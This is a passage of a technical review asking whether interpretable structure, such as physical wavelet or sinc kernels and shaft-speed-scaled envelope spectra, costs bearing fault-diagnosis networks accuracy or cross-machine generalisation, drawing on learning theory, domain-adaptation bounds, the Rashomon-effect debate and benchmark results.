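# Does built-in interpretable structure cost fault-diagnosis networks accuracy, or the ability to generalise across machines and operating conditions?

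## What is being constrained, and what would count as a cost?

Fault diagnosis means using measurements from a running machine to work out whether a part is damaged, and which one. In rotating machinery, the measurement is mostly vibration, recorded by an accelerometer on the housing, and the damaged part is very often a bearing. *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) cites statistics in which rolling bearings account for 40 to 70% of failures in electric motors and the drives attached to them.

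Neural networks can learn to diagnose faults from labelled recordings, and many reach high scores, but an engineer deciding whether to stop a production line gets only a label, without a reason. One remedy is to build the network from parts that already have a meaning: filters in the shape of a wavelet (a short pulse that oscillates and dies away), layers that copy the steps of a known signal-processing algorithm, or a last layer that compares each signal with a typical example of every fault. Most published comparisons report no loss of accuracy from such parts, even though they narrow the range of functions the network can fit. Chen (2025), in *Research on Interpretability of Deep Learning for Intelligent Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery*, a doctoral thesis from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested three networks of this kind on a planetary gear system and concluded that the added constraints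 gave no cause for concern about performance. How widely such a conclusion applies depends on the constraint and the test data.

### Impacts, resonances and fault frequencies

A ball bearing consists of two steel rings, balls that roll between them, and a cage that keeps the balls apart. Usually the outer ring sits still in the housing and the inner ring turns with the shaft. If the track of the outer ring has a small crack, each ball that rolls over it strikes it and makes the bearing and the structure around it vibrate briefly at their natural frequencies. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) models the signal as a regular series of impulses, each of which sets off a response of the whole system.

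The signal therefore contains two largely unrelated frequencies. One is the pitch of the ringing, which depends on the structure. *A Primer on Vibrational Ball Bearing Feature Generation* (Tom, 2015), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives the natural frequencies of bearing components as 2 to 8 kHz. The other is the rate of the blows, called the fault frequency, which is often around a hundred a second. It depends only on the geometry of the bearing and the speed of the shaft, and it differs according to which part is damaged.

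The formulas follow from the assumption that the balls roll without slipping. Let the shaft turn $f_r$ times a second, and let $N$ balls of diameter $d$ run on a circle of diameter $D$ through their centres, touching the rings at an angle $\alpha$. A ball between a still ring and a moving ring travels at half the speed of the moving surface, so the cage goes round at

$$f_c = \frac{f_r}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right).$$

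A point on the outer ring meets $N$ balls for every turn of the cage. A point on the inner ring meets $N$ balls for every turn that it gains on the cage. That gives

$$f_{\text{outer}} = N f_c = \frac{N}{2} f_r\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = N(f_r - f_c) = \frac{N}{2} f_r\left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right).$$

For example, the test bearings of Lessmeier and colleagues have eight balls, each 6.75 mm in diameter, on a circle 28.55 mm in diameter, with a contact angle of zero. At 1,500 revolutions per minute the shaft turns 25 times a second, and the formulas give 76.4 Hz for outer-ring damage and 123.6 Hz for inner-ring damage. The measured peaks were at 76.25 and 123.3 Hz. But Tom warns that calculated and measured values can differ by 5 to 10%, because real balls skid as well as roll.

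Damage on the inner ring produces a more complicated pattern. The damaged spot turns with the shaft and passes in and out of the zone where the bearing carries its load, so the blows get stronger and weaker once per revolution. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) describes this as amplitude modulation, with the fault frequency as the carrier. The spectrum has extra peaks on both sides of the fault frequency, spaced by the shaft frequency, which puts them at around 98 and 148 Hz in the example. A damaged ball can strike both rings as it spins, and its side peaks are spaced by the cage's rotation frequency.

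Similarly, a cracked or chipped gear tooth meshes once per revolution of its wheel and disturbs the steady vibration of the teeth each time. The instrument maker Brüel & Kjær lists gearbox faults among those that modulate the amplitude of a machine's characteristic frequencies.

An ordinary spectrum of the raw signal shows little of this, because much of the energy of the blows is in the ringing, at kilohertz frequencies, and other machine noise covers the low frequencies where the fault frequency lies. Engineers therefore analyse the outline of the signal, called its envelope, and ignore the ringing inside it. *HUST bearing* (Nguyen and Hoang, 2023) describes the procedure. The Hilbert transform shifts every frequency component of the signal $s(t)$ by 90 degrees, which gives a companion signal $h(t)$. The two signals together give the envelope, $E(t) = \sqrt{s(t)^2 + h(t)^2}$. The Fourier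 transform of $E(t)$ is the envelope spectrum, in which repeated impacts appear as peaks at the fault frequency and its multiples. The method needs a steady shaft speed; when the speed varies, analysts first resample the signal at equal steps of shaft angle.

Many interpretable networks have this signature built in as physical knowledge, but it describes only a small, localised defect. Wear or corrosion spread over a larger area produces broadband vibration, which Lessmeier and colleagues point out is hard to separate from noise. According to Tom, the peaks may vanish in the last stage of a bearing's life because the impacts lose their regular spacing. Healthy bearings also show some activity at the fault frequencies. A constraint that ties a network to these frequencies therefore suits a bearing with a fresh crack much better than one with a worn-out track.

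### From a window of vibration to a fault label

Most of these networks are one-dimensional convolutional networks, which work directly on the sensor's readings. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis*, a benchmark study of such models, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) cut each recording into windows of 1,024 readings. Each window is one example, with one label.

The basic operation is convolution. A kernel is a short list of weights, say 64 of them. The network lays the kernel over the first 64 readings, multiplies each reading by the weight above it, adds up the products, moves along and repeats. The sum comes out large wherever the signal resembles the kernel. With $x$ for the window, $w_k$ for the $k$-th kernel, $b_k$ for a constant and $*$ for the sliding operation, the output is

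$$h_k = \phi(w_k * x + b_k),$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer has many kernels, and each produces its own trace of matches along the window. A pooling step then shortens the traces by keeping only the largest value in every short stretch. Further layers of convolution and pooling work on the shortened traces, so later kernels respond to combinations of earlier matches over longer spans of time. The last layer weighs everything up into one score per class (healthy, inner ring, outer ring and so on), and the class with the highest score is the label. Training consists of adjusting all the weights, over many labelled windows, so that the scores for the right classes rise.

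This procedure does not guarantee that a kernel will look like anything an engineer would recognise, or that the network can use fault frequencies at all. The Paderborn recordings have 64,000 readings per second, so a window of 1,024 readings lasts 16 milliseconds. The blows of the outer-ring fault in the example come 13 milliseconds apart, so such a window holds one or two blows, too few to measure their rate. A network that labels it correctly must be using something else, such as the shape of the ringing. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) used windows of 16,000 readings from the same source, which last a quarter of a second and hold about nineteen blows.

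### Built in, or explained afterwards

*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 102 articles, distinguishes models that are interpretable through constraints on their structure from methods that explain a model after training. In this report, built-in interpretability is meaning that the design imposes on a network before training (many papers call it ante-hoc), and post hoc explanation is the analysis of a trained network. The surveyed articles on fault diagnosis tended to use built-in interpretability, while those on predicting remaining life tended to use post hoc methods.

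The study by Decker and colleagues is a clear case of post hoc explanation, because it left the trained network's weights and predictions unchanged. Standard methods can mark which individual readings in a window contributed to a prediction, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from marks scattered along a vibration trace. They therefore put a fixed mathematical conversion in front of the network, so that the same methods assign importance to frequencies in the envelope spectrum. For one real outer-ring fault, this showed that a convolutional network had relied mainly on the peak at the fault frequency, as an expert would.

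Post hoc explanation may mislead, but it cannot lower accuracy because it does not change the labels the network predicts. A loss of accuracy or generalisation can only arise where the designer has restricted the network itself, and a designer can do that in five places.

A designer can constrain the input by feeding the network a quantity that already has a meaning. *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) uses the envelope spectrum, with its frequency axis rescaled to multiples of the shaft speed. In the first layer, the designer can require every kernel to follow a formula from signal processing, such as a wavelet, so that training adjusts only a few parameters. A filter of this kind is called a physical kernel. Middle layers can each carry out one step of a known algorithm. The decision layer can classify a signal by its similarity to a learned prototype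 of each fault, as one of the networks in Chen's thesis does. The designer can also constrain the whole network, so that every operation from sensor to label is a named operation in signal processing or logic.

In all but the last case, the network outside the interpretable part is ordinary and unconstrained. This backbone usually contains most of the weights.

### Four costs, and how to measure them

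Most papers report accuracy, the share of test examples that get the right label. It is easy to grasp and depends heavily on the mix of examples. If a fraction $p$ of them come from damaged bearings, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)\times\text{share of healthy examples recognised} + p\times\text{share of damaged examples recognised}.$$

In the Paderborn collection 26 of 32 bearings are damaged. A program that answered "damaged" every time would be right about 81% of them.

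Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, prefer AUROC, which does not depend on the mix of healthy and damaged examples. A network produces a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more damage but causes more false alarms. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn damaged example scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Vieira and colleagues compute it for each fault type and average the results. AUROC and accuracy measure different things, so a one-point loss in one is not directly comparable with a one-point loss in the other.

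On either measure, the cost of a constraint is the score of the unconstrained network minus the score of the constrained one on the same test data, so a negative cost is a gain. This cost depends on where the test data come from, and four sources are of interest.

The mildest test uses the same bearings, test rig (a laboratory machine that runs damaged parts to collect data), speeds and loads as training. Lower accuracy here would mean that the constrained network cannot fit patterns that an unconstrained one can.

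A network may also have to diagnose bearings it has never seen. Every bearing has peculiarities unrelated to its damage, and a network can learn to recognise a bearing by them. If recordings of one bearing appear in both training and test data, the network can get the label right just by recognising the bearing. This is a form of data leakage, and it raises the test score through a link between bearing and label that will be absent in use. A bearing-wise split prevents this by putting all recordings of a physical bearing in either the training data or the test data. Vieira and colleagues argue for such a split because maintenance crews replace bearings, and the diagnosis has to work on the new ones.

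A change of operating condition, meaning speed, load or torque, poses another problem. If the shaft in the example bearing slows from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute, inner-ring damage produces blows at 74.2 Hz, very close to the 76.4 Hz that meant outer-ring damage at the higher speed. A network that had learned the absolute frequency would mistake the inner-ring damage for outer-ring damage. Researchers usually test for this with a condition-wise split, which puts different speeds or loads in training and test. The same physical bearings may still appear in both, so a good score can come partly from recognising them.

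Moving to another machine changes nearly everything at once, including the number and size of the bearing's balls, the resonances of the housing and the position of the sensor. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution. Domain generalisation means training on some domains and testing on another that contributed nothing to training. If some unlabelled or a few labelled recordings from the test domain are available for training, the task is domain adaptation, which is easier. Many papers call each combination of speed and load a domain, so a "cross-domain" result may come from a single test rig.

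These four costs can differ in sign. Decker and colleagues compared their networks with a fully readable rule, which reported a fault when the outer-ring frequency and its multiples held more than a set share of the energy in the envelope spectrum. All models trained on artificial damage at 1,500 revolutions per minute. On real damage, the convolutional network found 96% of the faults and the rule 75%. On a set recorded at 900 revolutions per minute, the network found 58% and the rule 84%. The rule raised many more false alarms on that second set, and they had tuned its threshold separately on each dataset, an advantage the networks did not get. Still, the first result alone would have been a poor guide to which method found more faults in the second set.

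A study can attribute a difference in score to the constraint only if it holds everything else fixed. Both networks should have the same backbone, and ideally the unconstrained one has an ordinary layer of the same size in place of the interpretable layer. They should also use the same data, split, window length and form of input. Zhao and colleagues found that spectra gave higher accuracy than raw signals on all seven datasets they evaluated, so comparing a constrained network that receives spectra with an unconstrained one that receives raw vibration would mainly measure the effect of the input. They also complained that researchers choose different inputs and settings and rarely publish code, which leads to unfair comparisons.

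Tuning is harder to check from outside. Every network has settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the number of kernels, and a new design that its inventors adjusted for weeks will tend to beat one left at its defaults. Both should get the same number of tuning trials, on data kept apart from the final test. Vieira and colleagues choose settings on a handful of splits, then retrain and score the chosen version on 100 others. The spread across those runs also indicates whether a one-point gap is more than chance variation.

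### The datasets

A few public datasets recur throughout this literature. All come from laboratory rigs.

| Dataset | Bearings | Speed (rev/min) | Load | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU (Case Western Reserve University, US) | 18 damaged and 2 healthy in the selection of Vieira and colleagues | 1,797 down to 1,720 | 0 to 3 hp | Artificial, by electric spark |
| Paderborn (Germany) | 26 damaged, 6 healthy | 900 or 1,500 | Torque 0.1 or 0.7 Nm; radial force 400 or 1,000 N | 12 artificial, 14 from accelerated wear |
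| Ottawa (Canada) | 20, each recorded healthy and then at two severities | 1,750 | 500 N | Inner ring, outer ring, ball or cage |
| HUST (Hanoi, Vietnam) | 28 damaged, 5 healthy, of five sizes | Steady, plus run-ups from rest | 0, 200 or 400 W | Artificial, 0.2 mm wire-cut cracks |

The HUST figures come from the list of files in the dataset paper; the text of Nguyen and Hoang speaks of 30 damaged bearings.

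CWRU is the most popular dataset and the least demanding. Zhao and colleagues advised against using it to rank methods because basic models already score very high on it. When both networks score near 100%, a finding of "no cost" carries little information. Its operating conditions also barely differ. The recordings in Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* cover motor loads from 0 to 3 horsepower, and the university's *Normal Baseline Data* gives the matching speeds as 1,797, 1,772, 1,750 and 1,730 revolutions per minute. Fault frequencies therefore shift by about 4% across the range, which is less than the 5 to 10% by which a real bearing can depart from the formula, according to Tom's figures.

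The Paderborn dataset includes recordings at two speeds, 1,500 and 900 rpm, and enough bearings for a bearing-wise split. Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* page confirms that all the bearings are type 6203. The dataset also separates artificial damage from "real" damage, though the latter came from accelerated ageing rather than normal service. Lessmeier and colleagues suspected that spark-cut trenches, with their abrupt edges, resemble real damage poorly, so they ran 108 bearings under excessive load with thin oil until 18 of them developed damage, mostly pits from metal fatigue.

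Ottawa has five bearings for each fault type but only one speed and load, so it can test generalisation to unseen bearings but not to new operating conditions. HUST varies the bearing size on one rig. None of the four datasets can show by itself how a network performs on another machine, so a study of that has to train on one dataset and test on another.

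## Why might a constraint lower accuracy, and why might it raise it?

A network whose kernels must be wavelets can represent fewer functions than one whose kernels are free. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, base their theory only on this kind of restriction. They leave interpretability undefined because there is no agreed definition. Instead, they suppose that somebody has judged some of the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, the set a learner could produce, to be interpretable, and ask what happens when the learner must choose from this subset, $\mathcal{H}_I$. The judgement may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training data. An engineer's choice of wavelet formula meets this condition if it is made before training, but not if it is made after trying ten formulas on the training data.

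### Approximation error and estimation error

Let $R(h)$ be the probability that a classifier $h$ mislabels a new example, and $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ the lowest such probability in the set $\mathcal{H}$. If training ends with the classifier $\hat{h}$, its error splits into two parts:

$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

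The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the set. The estimation error arises because training uses only a finite sample and may select a classifier that fits chance patterns in that sample.

The best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set, so a constraint either raises the approximation error or leaves it alone. The same holds for the training loss: whatever the constrained network can reach, the free one could in principle match. But a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidents. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest gap between training error and true error anywhere in the set is at most of the order of

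$$\sqrt{\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $V$, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest group of examples that the set can label in every possible way. A subset never has a larger $V$ than the full set.

The net change in error from a constraint is therefore the rise in approximation error minus the fall in estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can occur. If the data far outnumber $V$ for the free set, estimation error is already small, so the constraint can do little to reduce it. With moderate data, the constraint can raise accuracy. They add that on easy problems, where the free set contains a nearly perfect classifier, the free set's estimation error can shrink in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$. A constrained set without such a classifier may lose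 that advantage.

All this assumes that training finds the lowest training loss, but it may not. Training may get stuck with an unconstrained network but not with a constrained one, or the reverse. Dziugaite and colleagues give an extreme example of the reverse, a rule of the form "A or B or C" in which each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Finding a good rule of this form is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. The same rule can be rewritten in a much longer, less readable form that gives identical answers, and searching for a rule in that form is feasible. An interpretable network can therefore lose accuracy even when a good solution exists within its constraints.

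### A kernel learned from ten windows or a thousand

A toy problem shows how the amount of data can determine whether a constraint raises or lowers accuracy. Suppose one fault leaves a short pulse in a window of 64 readings, and another leaves the same pulse upside down. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each reading. The square root of the sum of the pulse's squared readings is 1.5. The classifier multiplies each reading by the matching kernel weight, adds up the products and uses the sign of the sum to choose the fault.

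The free kernel is the average of $n$ training windows, after turning the upside-down ones over, and has 64 adjustable weights. The constrained kernel must be a mixture of two fixed shapes, say a damped sine and a damped cosine, so it has two. The real pulse is not quite of that form. The best mixture has length 1.2 and captures 64% of the pulse's energy. If $r$ is the length of the part of the pulse that the kernel can represent and $q$ its number of weights, the accuracy is roughly

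$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + (q-1)/(n r^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction under the root is the noise that the kernel inherits from the training windows.

| Training windows | Free kernel (64 weights) | Constrained kernel (2 weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 88% |
| 25 | 85% | 88% |
| 100 | 91% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 88% |

The lines cross at about 50 windows. The constrained kernel has almost no estimation error even with ten windows, but its approximation error stays at about 12% however many windows are used. The free kernel's approximation error is 7%, but with ten windows, estimation error adds another 15 points. If the two shapes could reproduce the pulse exactly, the constrained kernel would do at least as well on average at every sample size.

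The formula depends on the number of independent examples, and vibration datasets contain fewer of these than their size suggests. One recording yields hundreds of windows, but they all come from the same bearing. Hundreds of windows per bearing may be plenty of data when a network is tested on the bearings used in training, but when it is tested on new bearings, the relevant number is closer to the number of bearings, which is 32 in the Paderborn collection. A constraint could therefore help on new bearings even if it looks useless on the bearings used in training.

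### When the test data come from somewhere else

A change of speed or machine breaks the assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution. The standard result for this case comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier $h$ that chooses between two labels, let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be its error on the source domain, where the training data come from, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error on the target domain. Then for every $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$,

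$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the domains look to this class of classifiers. Take any two classifiers in the class and note how often they disagree on source data and how often on target data. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce:

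$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr\nolimits_S[h \ne h'] - \Pr\nolimits_T[h \ne h']\big|.$$

The last term is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve on the two domains: $\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\right]$.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. If both do well on the source, they rarely disagree there. Their disagreement rate on the target can be higher by at most half the divergence. Since $h^*$ is seldom wrong on the target, $h$ cannot be wrong there much more often than the two disagree. When the divergence is estimated from unlabelled samples, Ben-David and colleagues add a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

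Shrinking the class can lower the divergence but raise the joint error. The divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, so it cannot rise when there are fewer pairs, while the joint error is a minimum over classifiers, so removing some of them cannot reduce it.

At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the bearing from the previous section has its outer-ring peak at 76.4 Hz and its inner-ring peak at 123.6 Hz. At 900, the peaks are at 45.8 and 74.2 Hz. Suppose both faults are equally common, the peaks are perfectly sharp, training uses only the higher speed, and the classifier makes no mistakes at that speed. The table compares an unrestricted class of rules with two of its subsets.

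| Class of rules | Half the divergence | Joint error λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule that uses peak frequency and shaft speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| "Inner ring" if the frequency is above a threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "Inner ring" if frequency divided by shaft speed is above a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unrestricted class contains a rule that is right at both speeds, but data from one speed don't distinguish it from rules that fail at the other. A threshold on absolute frequency is a harmful constraint, because no single threshold works at both speeds. Dividing by shaft speed puts the peaks at 3.05 and 4.95 at both speeds, so every rule that works at one works at the other. The two constraints are equally easy to interpret, but only dividing by shaft speed helps, because it matches the physics.

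The second row also shows how loose the bound can be, since it permits an error of 150% while the actual error is 50%. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so a constrained network with a lower bound than a free one may still make more mistakes on the target. A rise in $\lambda$ doesn't prove that accuracy fell either, because training might never have found the better joint classifier anyway.

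Measuring $\lambda$ is also difficult. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), quantifying it usually requires at least some labelled target data, which an engineer lacks when moving a network to a new machine. Removing the divergence may not be enough, because a layer that hides the difference between two machines may also hide the difference between two faults. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that $\lambda$ can become substantial as a network learns more transferable features, and *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that methods that alter the features also implicitly alter $\lambda$.

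### A constrained first layer and a free backbone

Constraining only the first layer can leave the network's expressive power almost unchanged if the layer's output still contains everything the backbone needs. The Fourier transform is fixed but invertible, so a sufficiently large backbone can compute from the spectrum anything it could have computed from the raw window. A bank of wavelet filters preserves nearly as much information if there are enough filters and together they cover every frequency that carries information.

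Counting a layer's outputs gives a rough check on whether it loses information. If a layer of 64 kernels moves along a window of 1,024 readings in steps of 16, it produces 64 traces of 64 values, or 4,096 numbers. With eight kernels it produces 512, and no linear layer can preserve 1,024 arbitrary readings in 512 numbers. The loss may be harmless if the missing part is noise. The nonlinear function after the convolution usually discards negative values, which loses more information unless the layer also contains a sign-flipped copy of each kernel.

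Some designs discard information that a diagnosis needs. Filters that all lie below 1 kHz miss the bearing's ringing at higher frequencies. A layer that passes on only the average energy in each frequency band over the whole window keeps the ringing but loses the timing of the impacts, so the network can't distinguish two faults with the same ringing. Very narrow filters carry a similar risk, and the next section includes a network with sine-shaped filters that did worse than an unconstrained one.

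The possible gain in estimation error looks small as well. An unconstrained first layer of 64 kernels with 64 weights each has 4,096 weights, while wavelets with two parameters per kernel need 128. If the rest of the network has 200,000 weights, the constraint removes about 2% of the total. Counting weights is a crude measure of what a network can fit, and a good first layer may still steer training towards better solutions. But the theory gives little reason to expect a large effect in either direction when the test data resemble the training data. Constraining the whole network could have a larger effect, because no unconstrained layers remain to compensate for a bad choice.

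### Is the trade-off a myth?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls this a myth and criticises a widely reproduced diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

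Rudin's claim is limited to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of previous arrests. Rudin finds that deep networks and boosted trees often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules. For example, a model with three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

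An interpretable model can also help people find and correct errors in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from trouble tickets and cable records, some from the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The large improvements came when the team could read a model, notice an error in the data and correct it. Nearly all fault-diagnosis papers compare models on a fixed benchmark, which leaves out this benefit.

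Why should accurate simple models exist at all? Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, start from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four characters give incompatible accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose training loss is within a chosen margin of the best:

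$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\},$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the training loss, $\hat{f}$ the model with the lowest loss and $\theta$ the margin. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that this set takes up.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The Rashomon set must be large enough to contain a whole neighbourhood of models around some good one, and the simpler class must approximate complex models closely enough to have a member in every neighbourhood of that size. If both hold, at least one simple model lies in the set and so is almost as accurate as the best complex one. As an easy test, Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing many standard methods on the dataset. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile.

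Noise is the proposed reason for large sets of good models. When outcomes are partly random, complex models overfit, so their users switch to simpler model classes. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves that good models make up a larger share of shallow decision trees than of deeper ones, and finds the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 datasets.

The replies mostly limit how widely the argument applies. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) observes that a trade-off arises whenever none of the accurate models is interpretable, which can only be settled case by case. Semenova and colleagues concede that even if a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard. The word "interpretable" also covers many kinds of constraint. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, sees no evidence of a general trade-off but accepts that sparsity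 almost always lowers accuracy, especially in extremely small models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models which add up the separate effects of each variable lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many variables acting together.

The most important limit, from Rudin (2025) in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, is that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems such as image recognition than in noisy problems. In a noisy problem, the same input can have different outcomes, whereas a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair.

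Constraints seem more likely to lower accuracy in fault diagnosis on a test rig than in problems with noisy labels. The vibration is noisy, but it almost fully determines the fault label, since networks score near 100% on the CWRU data. Raw vibration also lacks the meaningful features that Rudin's original claim requires, though an envelope spectrum scaled to shaft speed has them. However, so many methods reach nearly the same score on CWRU that, by the test of Semenova and colleagues, its Rashomon set (the models that fit the training data about equally well) should be large. That would explain why constrained networks so often match free ones on CWRU. It would not show that they match on other machines, because two models that agree on the training data can behave very differently there.

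### Evidence from tables and language models

Older comparisons on tabular data found modest accuracy gaps. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 drug-research tasks, in which the best readable model trailed random forests, which average many decision trees, by less than 5% in accuracy on average. Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off on policy data.

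More recent figures come from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that a method beats its rival on a dataset (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). *TabAbax* (2026) reports results from November 2026 for 99 methods on 51 datasets. The most accurate readable method among them is the explainable boosting machine, which essentially adds up one learned curve per variable. LightGBM, a set of boosted decision trees, is a common opaque alternative. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, pretrained before it is applied to the dataset. All but Kumo-Tabular appear here in their tuned and combined versions.

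| Method | All datasets | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |

The overall Elo gap between the explainable boosting machine and LightGBM means that LightGBM should win on about 71% of datasets. At default settings the two are level, with ratings of 1,192 and 1,184, so the accuracy disadvantage appears here only after tuning. Elo counts wins but ignores their size. On average, the best method on each dataset has 21% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 17% less than LightGBM, which is a small difference.

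Kumo-Tabular's lead is a larger problem for Rudin, who wrote in July 2025 that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and could not make one. The leading method in the original *TabArena* ranking, from June 2025, was 37 points ahead of LightGBM. By November 2026 the lead had grown to 547. Some of the datasets may be less noisy than those Rudin had in mind, but interpretable models now clearly perform worse than the best opaque models on this benchmark, and the gap has widened because the opaque models improved.

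There is less evidence on how interpretable models perform when the data changes. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and included a test under distribution shift. They tested no opaque model, so their results rank the interpretable methods but don't show whether interpretability lowers accuracy. Their shift also changed only the proportions of outcomes, for instance by putting more positive cases in the test set, whereas a new machine changes the signals themselves.

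In some language models, the constraint covers the whole network. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest versions. They then looked for the smallest part of each network that could still do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. This part was about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with the same training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

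At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the language models easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Making them larger recovered the lost ability, but Gao and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model of the same quality. A fault-diagnosis network is small enough that some extra computation might be practical. A physical kernel or a frequency axis scaled to shaft speed also adds knowledge about the task, which forcing weights to zero does not, so the drawbacks of sparsity in language models are a poor guide to those of physical constraints in a bearing monitor.

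## Do physical kernels in the first layer lower accuracy on the machine they were trained on?

In most published tests on the training machine, physical kernels in the first layer raise accuracy, and they rarely lower it. The gains are larger than expected from the theory in the previous section, and some papers report improvements of ten points or more. This is partly because the kernel's shape suits the vibration well, and partly, it seems, because the unconstrained networks were badly trained.

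### SincNet: a filter with two cut-off frequencies

Physical first-layer kernels came from speech research. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, built SincNet to identify speakers from the raw sound wave. They had noticed that the first-layer kernels of ordinary networks often take noisy shapes that respond to several unrelated frequency bands at once, especially when training data are scarce. Every first-layer kernel in SincNet is instead a band-pass filter, which lets through the frequencies between a lower limit $f_1$ and an upper limit $f_2$ and blocks the rest. Training adjusts only these two limits in each kernel.

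An ideal filter of this kind multiplies every frequency inside the band by 1 and every other frequency by 0. The inverse Fourier transform turns that description into a kernel:

$$g[n] = 2f_2\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_2 n) - 2f_1\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_1 n) = \frac{\sin(2\pi f_2 n) - \sin(2\pi f_1 n)}{\pi n},$$

where $\mathrm{sinc}(x) = \sin(x)/x$, $n$ counts readings from the middle of the kernel, and the frequencies are fractions of the sampling rate. The ideal kernel is infinitely long. Ravanelli and Bengio cut it to 251 readings and multiplied it by a window $w[n]$ that tapers towards the ends, which reduces the ripples that cutting causes. They also took absolute values inside the formula so that $f_1$ cannot become negative and $f_2$ cannot fall below $f_1$.

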